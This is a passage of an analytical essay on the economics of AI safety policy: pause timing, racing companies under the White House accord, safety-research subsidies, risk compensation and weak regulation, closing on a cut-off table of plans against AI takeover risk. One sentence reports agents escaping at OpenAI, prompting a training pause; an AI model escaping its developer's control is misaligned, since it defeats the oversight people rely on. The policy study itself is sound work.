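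The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. The model values services by their square root. If it used the fourth root, the dividing line would be 240 per cent of the compute, more than customers could ever use, so drawing on capability research would always sacrifice less than drawing on customer services. A regulator could hardly base a rule on a dividing line that depends so heavily on this assumption.

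The extra fall in hazard from slowing capability research is more robust, staying between 22 and 28 per cent when Gan changes the assumptions about when and how the danger arises. But if research productivity is below about 16 per cent of the fitted value, the longer exposure outweighs the extra time to learn, and taking compute from customers reduces the hazard more.

### One group's judgments

Most of these figures are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, and Gan assumed most of the others, such as the equal split between state and step hazard and the square-root returns to compute. He says the results show what the example implies and are not estimates.

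The fitted learning rate depends heavily on the 40 per cent risk left by the imagined pause. The rate would be 0.117 a month if that risk were 30 per cent, and 0.060 if it were 50 per cent. A year of learning would then leave 25 or 49 per cent of the later hazard, respectively, instead of 36 per cent. In the simpler calculation, delay and learning would stop being complements after about 9 or 17 months, instead of 12.

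Gan attributes the whole reduction to a year of learning, but the 40 per cent figure also described a risk cap, under which companies would make their systems safer in other ways too. If learning accounted for only half of the reduction on a logarithmic scale, the true rate would be about half the fitted rate.

When Gan simulates a ceiling on hazard directly, with the same year of delay, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 per cent to 64.5, far from the 40 per cent that the AI Futures Project expected of its cap. The simulated ceiling slows development late, when the models in use are dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project, however, wants to slow down late because it thinks time is more valuable then, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

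The model's baseline largely excludes this benefit by assumption. Over the full-speed takeoff, more compute and better models make capability research 28 times as fast, while safety research with a constant share of compute doesn't speed up. That lack of speedup seems implausible, given that AI agents are already inventing alignment methods. In a version where safety research also benefits from the growing compute, the ceiling lowers the risk by 74 percentage points instead of 10.5. The case for learning first is therefore much weaker than the baseline suggests, though the case for combining delay with research is stronger.

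### Whether knowledge carries over to stronger models

Learn-then-replay also assumes that what researchers learn from the first model protects equally well against the last one. The experiments with AI researchers described earlier gave mixed evidence on this, and little evidence about whether it holds for models that outperform every human expert.

Gan tests the assumption with a 12-month pause during which the compute used for capability research goes to safety research. In some cases safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and in some only half of the knowledge survives the rise in capability from 0 to 1.

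| Productivity at the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half of the knowledge doubles the risk that remains after the pause, and starting the pause at the best time makes up for little of the loss. A later pause is clearly better only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, a regulator with a ceiling on the hazard can't just wait for the best month, because the hazard may exceed the ceiling before the pause begins.

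The value of a delay also depends on how people learn about the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling the technology up and observing the results. They show that when both kinds of learning occur, the best worst-case guarantee comes from limiting the speed of scaling and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. A full pause stops the learning that comes from building stronger models. If most of what matters about dangerous AI can be learned only in that way, a year spent studying the first model is worth much less than 12 × 0.086.

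The promise of a ceiling and a deadline is especially sensitive to this. If half of the knowledge fades, learn-then-replay requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, up from 0.69 times. Even a regulator who fully trusted the fitted rate could not then keep both promises with this plan.

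## Racing companies, safety spending and a common speed rule

A company that slows down, or moves compute from capability research to safety, may lose ground to rivals that do neither. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety work but not speed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

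Each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team would make sure the controls work, an independent outsider would audit or evaluate them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results. The last three measures mostly check the first, so the four aren't separate safeguards. If the controls can't detect some dangerous behaviour, an auditor will notice it only with a better way of measuring it.

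The accord is voluntary for now, though its signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to text quoted by Gan. It contains no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish audit results and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

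On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

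### What one month costs a racing company

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends his takeoff model to three competing companies that go through the takeoff at the same time, each with its own models and growing stock of compute. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

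A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company ends up with a business worth one unit, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three units. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

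The next table, derived from Gan's equations, shows how a month's delay changes a company's expected payoff when all three companies put half their compute into capability research.

| | One company arrives a month later | All three arrive a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | +2.75% | +8.25% |
| Later income | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Worse odds of winning the prize | −2.5% | none |
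| Total | 0 | +8% |

A company that slows down alone breaks even, so it has no reason to do so, although all three would gain if they slowed down together. The company produces only a third of the industry's hazard and falls behind the other two if it slows down alone, while a delay by all three leaves their relative positions unchanged.

In general, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if

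V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the fall in cumulative hazard when all the companies arrive a month later, N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = ½, the right side is 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the condition is just V ≥ r, or 0.25 per cent, which is 33 times easier to meet.

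Nobody has measured κ, the strength of the prize incentive. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the κ that makes this split optimal for them. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the discount rate and the shared hazard don't explain. The model shows how strong the prize incentive would have to be to produce this split, but not that real companies are racing for a prize.

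### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

The common rule in the model is the research share that maximises the companies' joint payoff. That payoff excludes what customers gain from AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
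| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months each company has about 2,900 times as much as at the start. A share of 0.06 per cent is then more than the company's entire original stock, so it does not amount to a complete halt. However, steady doubling for almost six years is a strong assumption.

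A rule for American companies alone probably couldn't last 69 months, since China could catch up much sooner. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the common rule lowers the risk only to 47 per cent. The 6 per cent figure better describes the result of an international agreement.

Removing the prize for speed closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. But this share depends on which of the two causes of racing disappears first. If each company first counts in full the hazard that its own research adds, perhaps because a law makes it liable for its rivals' losses, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the prize for speed then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

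The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of its hazard gives every private gain, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Compared with the common rule, the shared hazard alone adds 6 points of risk, the contest alone adds 27, and both together add 69. The causes are therefore complements, which makes the remedies substitutes. A policy that removes either cause eliminates most of the added risk, leaving less for a remedy aimed at the other cause to remove.

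Publishing research could remove both causes. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would move the whole industry forward and raise the hazard for everyone. Companies would slow to the pace that the common rule would set, even without a speed limit. Gan describes this as an ideal case. A delay before publication would give a company a head start again, companies could keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

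### Adding safety research to a speed rule

Gan also has every company in the model give a larger share of its compute to safety research. Raising the share from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the racing risk from 75 to 67.5 per cent, and raising it to 25 per cent lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent. He contrasts the 53.6 per cent with a risk of 4.1 per cent under a common speed rule, but the 4.1 per cent combines the rule with the larger safety share. With the rule alone, the risk is 5.8 per cent.

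The table adds the common rule with a 12-month limit. Its 25 per cent column uses the earlier result for a takeoff slowed by a year.

| | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 25% for safety | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75.0% | 53.6% | 21.4 points |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Common rule, no time limit | 5.8% | 4.1% | 1.7 points |

With no time limit, the safety share and the rule are clearly substitutes. The safety share alone lowers the risk by 21.4 points and the rule alone by 69.2, which adds up to more than the 75 points of risk at the start. Together they lower it by 70.9. They are also substitutes when measured by cumulative hazard, which starts at 1.39. The safety share alone removes 0.62, the rule alone 1.33 and both together 1.34.

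With the 12-month limit, the two measures become complements in probability but remain substitutes in cumulative hazard. Separately they reduce risk by 21 and 28 points, a total of 49, while together they reduce it by 59. They remove 0.62 and 0.75 of cumulative hazard separately, a total of 1.37, but only 1.21 together.

A moderate speed rule therefore makes extra safety research more valuable, partly because it stops companies from racing faster when safety improves. A very strict rule makes the extra research nearly worthless, but only because the companies already do some safety research. If the companies in the model learned nothing about safety, even a common rule would not slow them down.

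The two policies also leave customers with very different shares of compute. When 25 per cent is reserved for safety, the racing companies put the other 75 per cent into capability research and leave customers nothing. Under the common rule with the usual 5 per cent for safety, customers get almost 95 per cent, though they wait years for better models. This difference doesn't matter to companies in the model, because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers during the takeoff. Real companies need that revenue, which could lead them to race either harder or less hard.

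The racing risk is also sensitive to the strength of the contest. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk would be 49 per cent, and if it mattered twice as much, 81. Having two companies instead of three would lower it to 53 per cent, about as much as giving safety research five times its share. (This assumes that the whole industry is equally dangerous at a given speed, however many companies it contains.)

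### When the starting risk is lower

Many people would consider a starting risk of 75 per cent much too high. Gan repeats the calculation with 25 per cent, refitting both the learning rate and the contest.

| | Starting risk of 75% | Starting risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Fall in cumulative hazard from a month's delay by all | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Gap closed by the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
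| Gap closed by the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still removes most of the risk, but the contest is no longer the larger cause on average. When the starting risk is lower, a smaller prize is enough to explain why a company hurries. If that risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. AI researchers in a survey he cites gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Someone who agrees with them should expect little from policies that only make arriving first less profitable.

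Gan doesn't report the effect of a 25 per cent safety share at this lower starting risk, so the interaction between the speed rule and safety spending is unknown. It is probably negative if the rule has no time limit, because extra safety research could remove at most the remaining 3.8 points with the rule in place, compared with about 13 without it if the companies kept to their original speed.

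### When only one company slows down

If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 per cent share on its own, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 per cent of compute to 35. The risk falls from 75 per cent to 57, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Milder restraint is similarly ineffective when only one company adopts it. If that company goes down to 10 per cent, the risk is 68 per cent, compared with 52 if all three do the same.

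On the hazard scale, the company that slows to 0.06 per cent does better, achieving 41 per cent of what the rule does. Avoiding a catastrophe requires all three companies to avoid causing one, so a company's restraint adds more to the chance of survival when the others are also careful, and adds least when it is the first to slow down.

Near the racing speed, rivals respond to one company's restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each company keeps, and by speeding up if it's worth less. Gan's example is at this boundary. So a smaller prize could make one company's restraint less effective, although it would also weaken the race as a whole.

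A voluntary pledge by all three companies to limit their speed would probably not last. If the other two kept to the common rule's pace, a company that arrived a month earlier would raise its expected payoff by 2.75 per cent through earlier income and a better chance of the prize. Its share of the extra hazard would lower that payoff by less than 0.1 per cent. An enforceable pledge would have to satisfy competition law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

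### What the accord can change

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Turning the four promises into law would make them binding but still let the companies choose their speed. He accepts that the audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, as in the fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the racing risk would fall to 66 per cent.

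The 53.6 per cent is a generous estimate of what the accord could achieve this way, because none of its promises requires companies to spend 25 per cent, or any other share, of their compute on safety. The auditors might find that a company is doing too little, but the company could ignore them without penalty, and the public might never learn about it.

The prediction about speed depends almost entirely on the model's assumption that audits affect only safety effort. A real auditor might warn a board that an AI system isn't ready, and the board might delay it, particularly if the company's own controls had just failed. That would slow the company down without any speed rule, though the delay would still put it at a disadvantage in the race.

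The accord could also make a later speed rule more practical. If the auditors hired this month develop better methods, they could supply some of the measurements needed for a risk cap, though imposing the cap would still require political will.

### Compute prices and the cost of safety

Gan fixes the amount of safety research and lets companies choose their speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies choose both. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), which produce

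performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here, s is the odds that the company doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75 per cent chance of safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how well extra compute works, and θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Jensen and colleagues solved the game numerically. They had good evidence that performance follows a power law of this kind, but much less evidence that safety does.

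Combining the two functions makes s proportional to X_s^α / X_p^(θβ), a multiplicative form whose inputs are safety compute and restraint on performance. But s is the odds of safety, not the probability, so whether the inputs are complements or substitutes in raising the probability depends on how safe the company already is. If quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds, and so does cutting performance compute to a quarter, a company with a 25 per cent chance of safety reaches 40 per cent with one measure and 57 with both. The second measure adds more than the first, so they are complements. From 75 per cent, the chance rises to 86 and then 92, so they are substitutes.

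If compute becomes more expensive, for example because of a tax, companies buy less of it for both safety research and performance. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical companies, this increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α = β = ½ and each company halves its compute without changing how it divides it, each company's odds of safety rise by 19 per cent when θ = 1.5 and fall by 16 per cent when θ = 0.5. They rise in the first case because the loss of performance helps safety more than the loss of safety research hurts it.

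A small subsidy for a single company can increase the danger, but a very large one can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided that the company would itself suffer from a disaster. With a very large subsidy, the company's rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. Gan's common rule reduces the pressure to race by keeping companies level, whereas this subsidy does so by letting one of them win, so a government would need to trust that company a great deal.

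The effect of a safety subsidy also depends on which company receives it. A subsidy usually helps if the company believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals believe, but often makes matters worse if the company is only slightly more cautious. When one company is more productive and higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, it is better to subsidise the more productive company, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them and encourages both to cut corners on safety.

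Technical research can change which policy works. If researchers found ways to make powerful systems safe more cheaply, θ would fall. If it fell from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example, a compute tax that had made AI safer would now make it more dangerous, and a government that kept the tax would undo part of the researchers' gain.

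## When more of one input alone raises the risk

Under the weakest-link form, safety research that runs ahead of governance is wasted but harmless. But it could do harm if governments or companies respond to safer technology by taking bigger risks, or if only the most careful companies adopt a new technique and then fall behind. More governance can also do harm if a weak rule lets one developer leave the safety work to another.

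### Two states and a dangerous technology

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models it in a race between two states for a technology, such as an AI weapon, that gives a decisive advantage to the first state to use it successfully.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at one of three levels, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up. A state at the top level can use the technology without danger. Below that, it can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the middle level, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice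 when he allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it easier to stop an invasion but made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

The model assigns each state a harm of 1 from a disaster, 0 from winning the race, and between 0 and 1 from losing it. Stafford and colleagues call this last value "enmity", and it is closer to 1 the more the rivals fear each other's victory.

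If the states keep using the same versions, making the powerful version safer either lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. But it may also persuade them to switch from the weaker version to the powerful one, which may still be more dangerous.

The next table is only an illustration. It applies the model's equations to two states at the middle level, with the values from Stafford and colleagues' charts. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster per attempt. Where more than one outcome is stable, the table uses the least risky one, as they do.

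| Danger of the powerful version, per attempt | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Same, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 18% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, both states keep to the weaker version as long as the powerful one has more than about a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers cut that chance from 25 per cent to 18, both states switch to the powerful version, and the risk of the whole race more than doubles. After that, further improvements only make the powerful version safer, so the risk falls again, but it doesn't return to 8.7 per cent until the powerful version's chance of causing a disaster is down to about 8.3 per cent.

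At an enmity of 0.6, the states switch to the powerful version when its danger falls to about 34 per cent, because each will accept more danger to avoid losing. At 25 per cent they are already using it, so the same research cannot lead them to give up restraint, and it lowers the risk from 26.3 per cent to 18.9. The point after which every further safety improvement helps therefore comes at a higher level of danger when rivals are more hostile. Even so, more enmity never lowers the risk in this model and often raises it.

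If one state is ahead, the risk can jump twice as the powerful version gets safer. In the chart for an enmity of 0.3, the first jump comes at about 20 per cent, where the states would start using the powerful version if they drew level. The second comes at about 17 per cent, where both start using the most powerful version they have even before they draw level. Stafford and colleagues proved the basic result for level states under certain conditions, and found it numerically when one state is ahead. The basic result also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

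Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer. Suppose in the illustration that enmity is 0.3 and the powerful version has an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so both states use it. If researchers halve the danger of the weaker version, from 5 per cent to 2.5, both states go back to it, and the risk from the race falls from 18.9 per cent to 4.4. They also suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back their results until they can make the powerful version much safer. They worry, for example, that modest progress could persuade governments to use fully autonomous weapons while substantial dangers remain.

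### When a single company compensates

Safety improvements can backfire even without a race. A forum post, *notes on risk compensation*, considers one company that chooses how capable a system to release after others have done an amount S of safety work. If it releases a system of capability C, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The company values survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no release if S is less than k.

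The table shows the result when k is 1 and the company gains nothing from going above a capability of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Safety work lets the company have more capability at the same risk, and doubling S lets it have twice as much. At first the company adds so much capability that survival becomes less likely. Once it has all the capability it wants, further safety work makes survival more likely. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

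Extra risk-taking usually offsets only part of a safety improvement. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The evidence for a large effect seems strongest in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win a race. In Gan's racing model, companies also speed up when they do more safety research, but the risk still falls.

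How much compensation matters for AI depends on how much companies are holding back. A commenter on the forum post argued that companies currently show no "meaningful restraint", in which case safety work simply makes their systems safer. The post's writer largely agreed, but expected restraint to grow as AI became more capable and dangerous. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents escaped may be an early example of this restraint. A voluntary agreement to slow down would create more restraint, which companies might then drop if researchers reported good progress on safety.

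The commenter added that much technical work, including tests for dangerous abilities, helps companies agree on how large the risks are. This could prevent a disaster caused by one company underestimating them.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system. In a catastrophe, society would lose $1,000 billion, including $50 billion lost by the company. The company will release the system if the risk of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but if nobody else benefits, the release is good for society only if the risk is below 1 per cent. Research that lowers the risk from 25 per cent to 15 per cent then causes an expected net loss of $140 billion, because the company would not have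 released the system at 25 per cent.

Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block such a release. If the regulator refuses every system with a risk above 1 per cent, the same research does no harm, and research that gets the risk below that limit is beneficial. But the regulator would need a way to estimate the risk, which a risk cap also lacks.

A safety measure could be harmful even if nobody reacted to it. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI with a rock climber who is certain to fall before reaching the top. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. If an AI system is certain to fail eventually, a measure that postpones the failure until the system is more powerful makes the outcome worse. This argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If the later failure would be ten times as bad, the measure is still worth taking when it has more than a 90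 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether. That condition is demanding, but it is much easier to meet if somebody can stop the system from becoming more powerful.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

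Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60. This is weak evidence against strong risk compensation, because people who don't respond to the level of danger won't take more risks when it falls. But a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and real developers may pay more attention to a shared catastrophe. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

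### Careful companies that fall behind

The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can do harm by slowing down the wrong companies. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The argument has four premises. Companies with better AI improve it faster. Careful companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful companies will adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers propose than reckless ones will.

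The post compares three scenarios. In the worst, which the writer considers the present situation, researchers keep finding that more safeguards are necessary, but no government enforces them, so only the careful companies adopt them. Those companies fall slightly behind, investors move to their rivals, and the rivals use their better AI to improve it further, until the careful companies hardly matter. The second scenario has little safety research and little policy work. The careful companies still do some extra testing, but they fall so little behind that a lucky breakthrough can put them back in front. The best scenario combines strong research with strong policy, so every company has to meet the standards, and those that fail the tests slow down.

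A simple example, not in the post, shows how much a technique's cost matters. Suppose there are two companies, one careful and one reckless. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company leads when dangerous systems arrive and 30 per cent if the reckless one does. A new technique halves the risk from any company that uses it.

| Who uses the technique | Careful company's chance of leading | Risk of catastrophe |
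|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 20% |
| Only the careful company, at a high cost | 30% | 22.5% |
| Only the careful company, at a low cost | 45% | 18.8% |
| Both companies | 50% | 10% |

If the careful company adopts the technique alone, the risk falls only if its chance of leading stays above 40 per cent. The company was already fairly safe, so the technique reduces its danger only a little. Meanwhile, each percentage point it loses from its chance of leading goes to a company six times as dangerous as the careful one is with the technique. The risk is lowest when both companies use the technique. This doesn't necessarily require a law, because both may choose to use it if the burden is small enough.

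The main reply to the argument is that a system that does what its developer intends is also more useful, so companies have good commercial reasons to adopt many safety techniques unprompted. For example, training models on human ratings makes chatbots both more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests. The post's writer accepts part of this reply. One of the post's caveats is that research might reduce the computing power that safety testing needs, so careful companies would hardly slow down. The writer also calls the second premise perhaps the weakest, and concedes that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety.

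The reply works less well for techniques that make a system safer without making it more useful. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to concentrate on this work, because companies already have strong incentives to fund safety work that also makes their systems more useful. The advice is sensible because the research is neglected, but reckless companies are the least likely to use the results. So the uneven-adoption argument is strongest against the projects that outside funders have the best reason to support.

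A careful company could also abandon a costly technique once it falls behind, much as players in the experiment tended to take more risks when they were losing. The company would then have a better chance of leading than if it kept using the technique, but the technique would do little good.

The writer recommends spending more on lobbying and policy work, and taking the money from research only if necessary. In the example, a law requiring both companies to use the costly technique turns a 2.5-percentage-point increase in risk into a 10-point reduction. But researchers could achieve the same reduction without a law by making the technique cheap enough for both companies to adopt voluntarily. The argument therefore supports research on lowering the cost of safety as well as more advocacy. The relevant cost is that of using a technique, which may remain high even if AI researchers can discover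 the technique cheaply.

### A weak rule that lets a developer do less

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a case where governance reduces safety. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the resulting product safer. A government may set a minimum safety level for the model, the product, or both.

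In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is therefore 0.50 without any rule.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40 and sets no minimum for the developer. The product already meets this standard, but the rule allows the developer to profit by stopping its safety work altogether. The specialist then has to add the full 0.40 or leave the market, and staying is still slightly profitable. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. Without the rule, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping, because the specialist would add only 0.25.

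The table shows what happens under several rules, with the revenue always split equally.

| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the developer | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | None | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
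| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because it is too low for the developer to rely on. Between 0.375 and 0.50, safety drops to the minimum. Above 0.50, the minimum increases safety even if it applies only to the specialist, but in that case the developer leaves most of the work to the specialist and takes nearly all the profit. A minimum for the developer prevents this.

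Laufer and colleagues give an example where the two companies bargain over the revenue and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. The loss is small, but they prove that for any division of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer gets a larger share. In a simulation with three specialists, where both performance and safety mattered, a minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the developer avoided this.

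The last row of the table is Laufer and colleagues' example of a good rule. It doubles the product's safety and leaves both companies better off than without regulation. The companies couldn't have reached the same result with a promise alone, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised. A law that binds both makes the promise credible, which the researchers think may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

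The result depends on customers paying for safety. Otherwise, the companies in the model would do no safety work unless a rule required it, so a weak rule would have nothing to displace. Customers pay for a medical product that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay extra for an AI system that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for everyday harms than for the largest risks, though developers also do some safety work to protect their reputation.

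### Inputs with a negative marginal value

None of the CES forms can represent these cases, because they never give an input a negative marginal value. Economists often justify this by assuming that people can throw away what they don't need, but nobody can take back a published result once it has persuaded a government to use a more dangerous weapon.

A small change to the both-needed formula allows for harm. In the example with two companies, let r be the chance that researchers find the costly technique and g the chance that a law then makes both companies use it. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

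Y = r × [10g − 2.5(1 − g)] = r × (12.5g − 2.5)

The second term in the brackets is a penalty for research that succeeds without governance. More research raises the risk if the chance of a law is below 20 per cent, and lowers it if the chance is above that. The cross-partial is 12.5, so research and governance are strong complements. If the technique costs little but only the careful company would adopt it voluntarily, research reduces the risk by 1.25 points without a law and by 10 points with one, so the cross-partial is 8.75. If both companies would adopt it voluntarily, research reduces the risk by 10 points with or without a law, so research and governance do not interact.

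Whether risk compensation makes research and governance complements depends on what the governance does. If a treaty bans the powerful version in the two-state race, research on that version can no longer raise the risk, so research and the ban are complements. But an agreement might only reduce enmity, say from 0.6 to 0.3. When the powerful version has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster, this agreement lowers the risk of the race from 26.3 per cent to 8.7 per cent. Once research has cut that chance to 18 per cent, the agreement no longer lowers the risk, because the states use the powerful version at either level of enmity. Research and this kind of agreement are therefore substitutes.

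In the model by Laufer and colleagues, governance can have a negative marginal value because a slightly stricter rule for the specialist can cause the developer to do less safety work. Delay can also have a negative marginal value if it only prolongs exposure to dangerous models and researchers learn nothing in the meantime.

In all these cases except the climber and useless delay, the harm comes from losing caution or safety work. A state stops holding back, a careful company loses its influence over how AI develops, or a developer leaves safety to its customer. Where companies are already going as fast as they can and doing nothing for safety, an extra input may be wasted, but it has much less caution or safety work to displace.

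All three main arguments are theoretical. Stafford and colleagues proved their results for simplified games, as did Laufer and colleagues, and the uneven-adoption argument is a chain of plausible premises without data. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects is in AI development, and the evidence from cars and racing concerns people who mostly endanger themselves. Guest and colleagues list three ways besides the dangerous valley that alignment work could backfire, but they still expect supporting this work to be highly beneficial if funders and governments take precautions.

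## Takeover risk at five levels of political will

Researchers have to choose their projects long before they know what precautions companies and governments will take. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations they could end up in, ordered by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the work aims at |
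|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety research |
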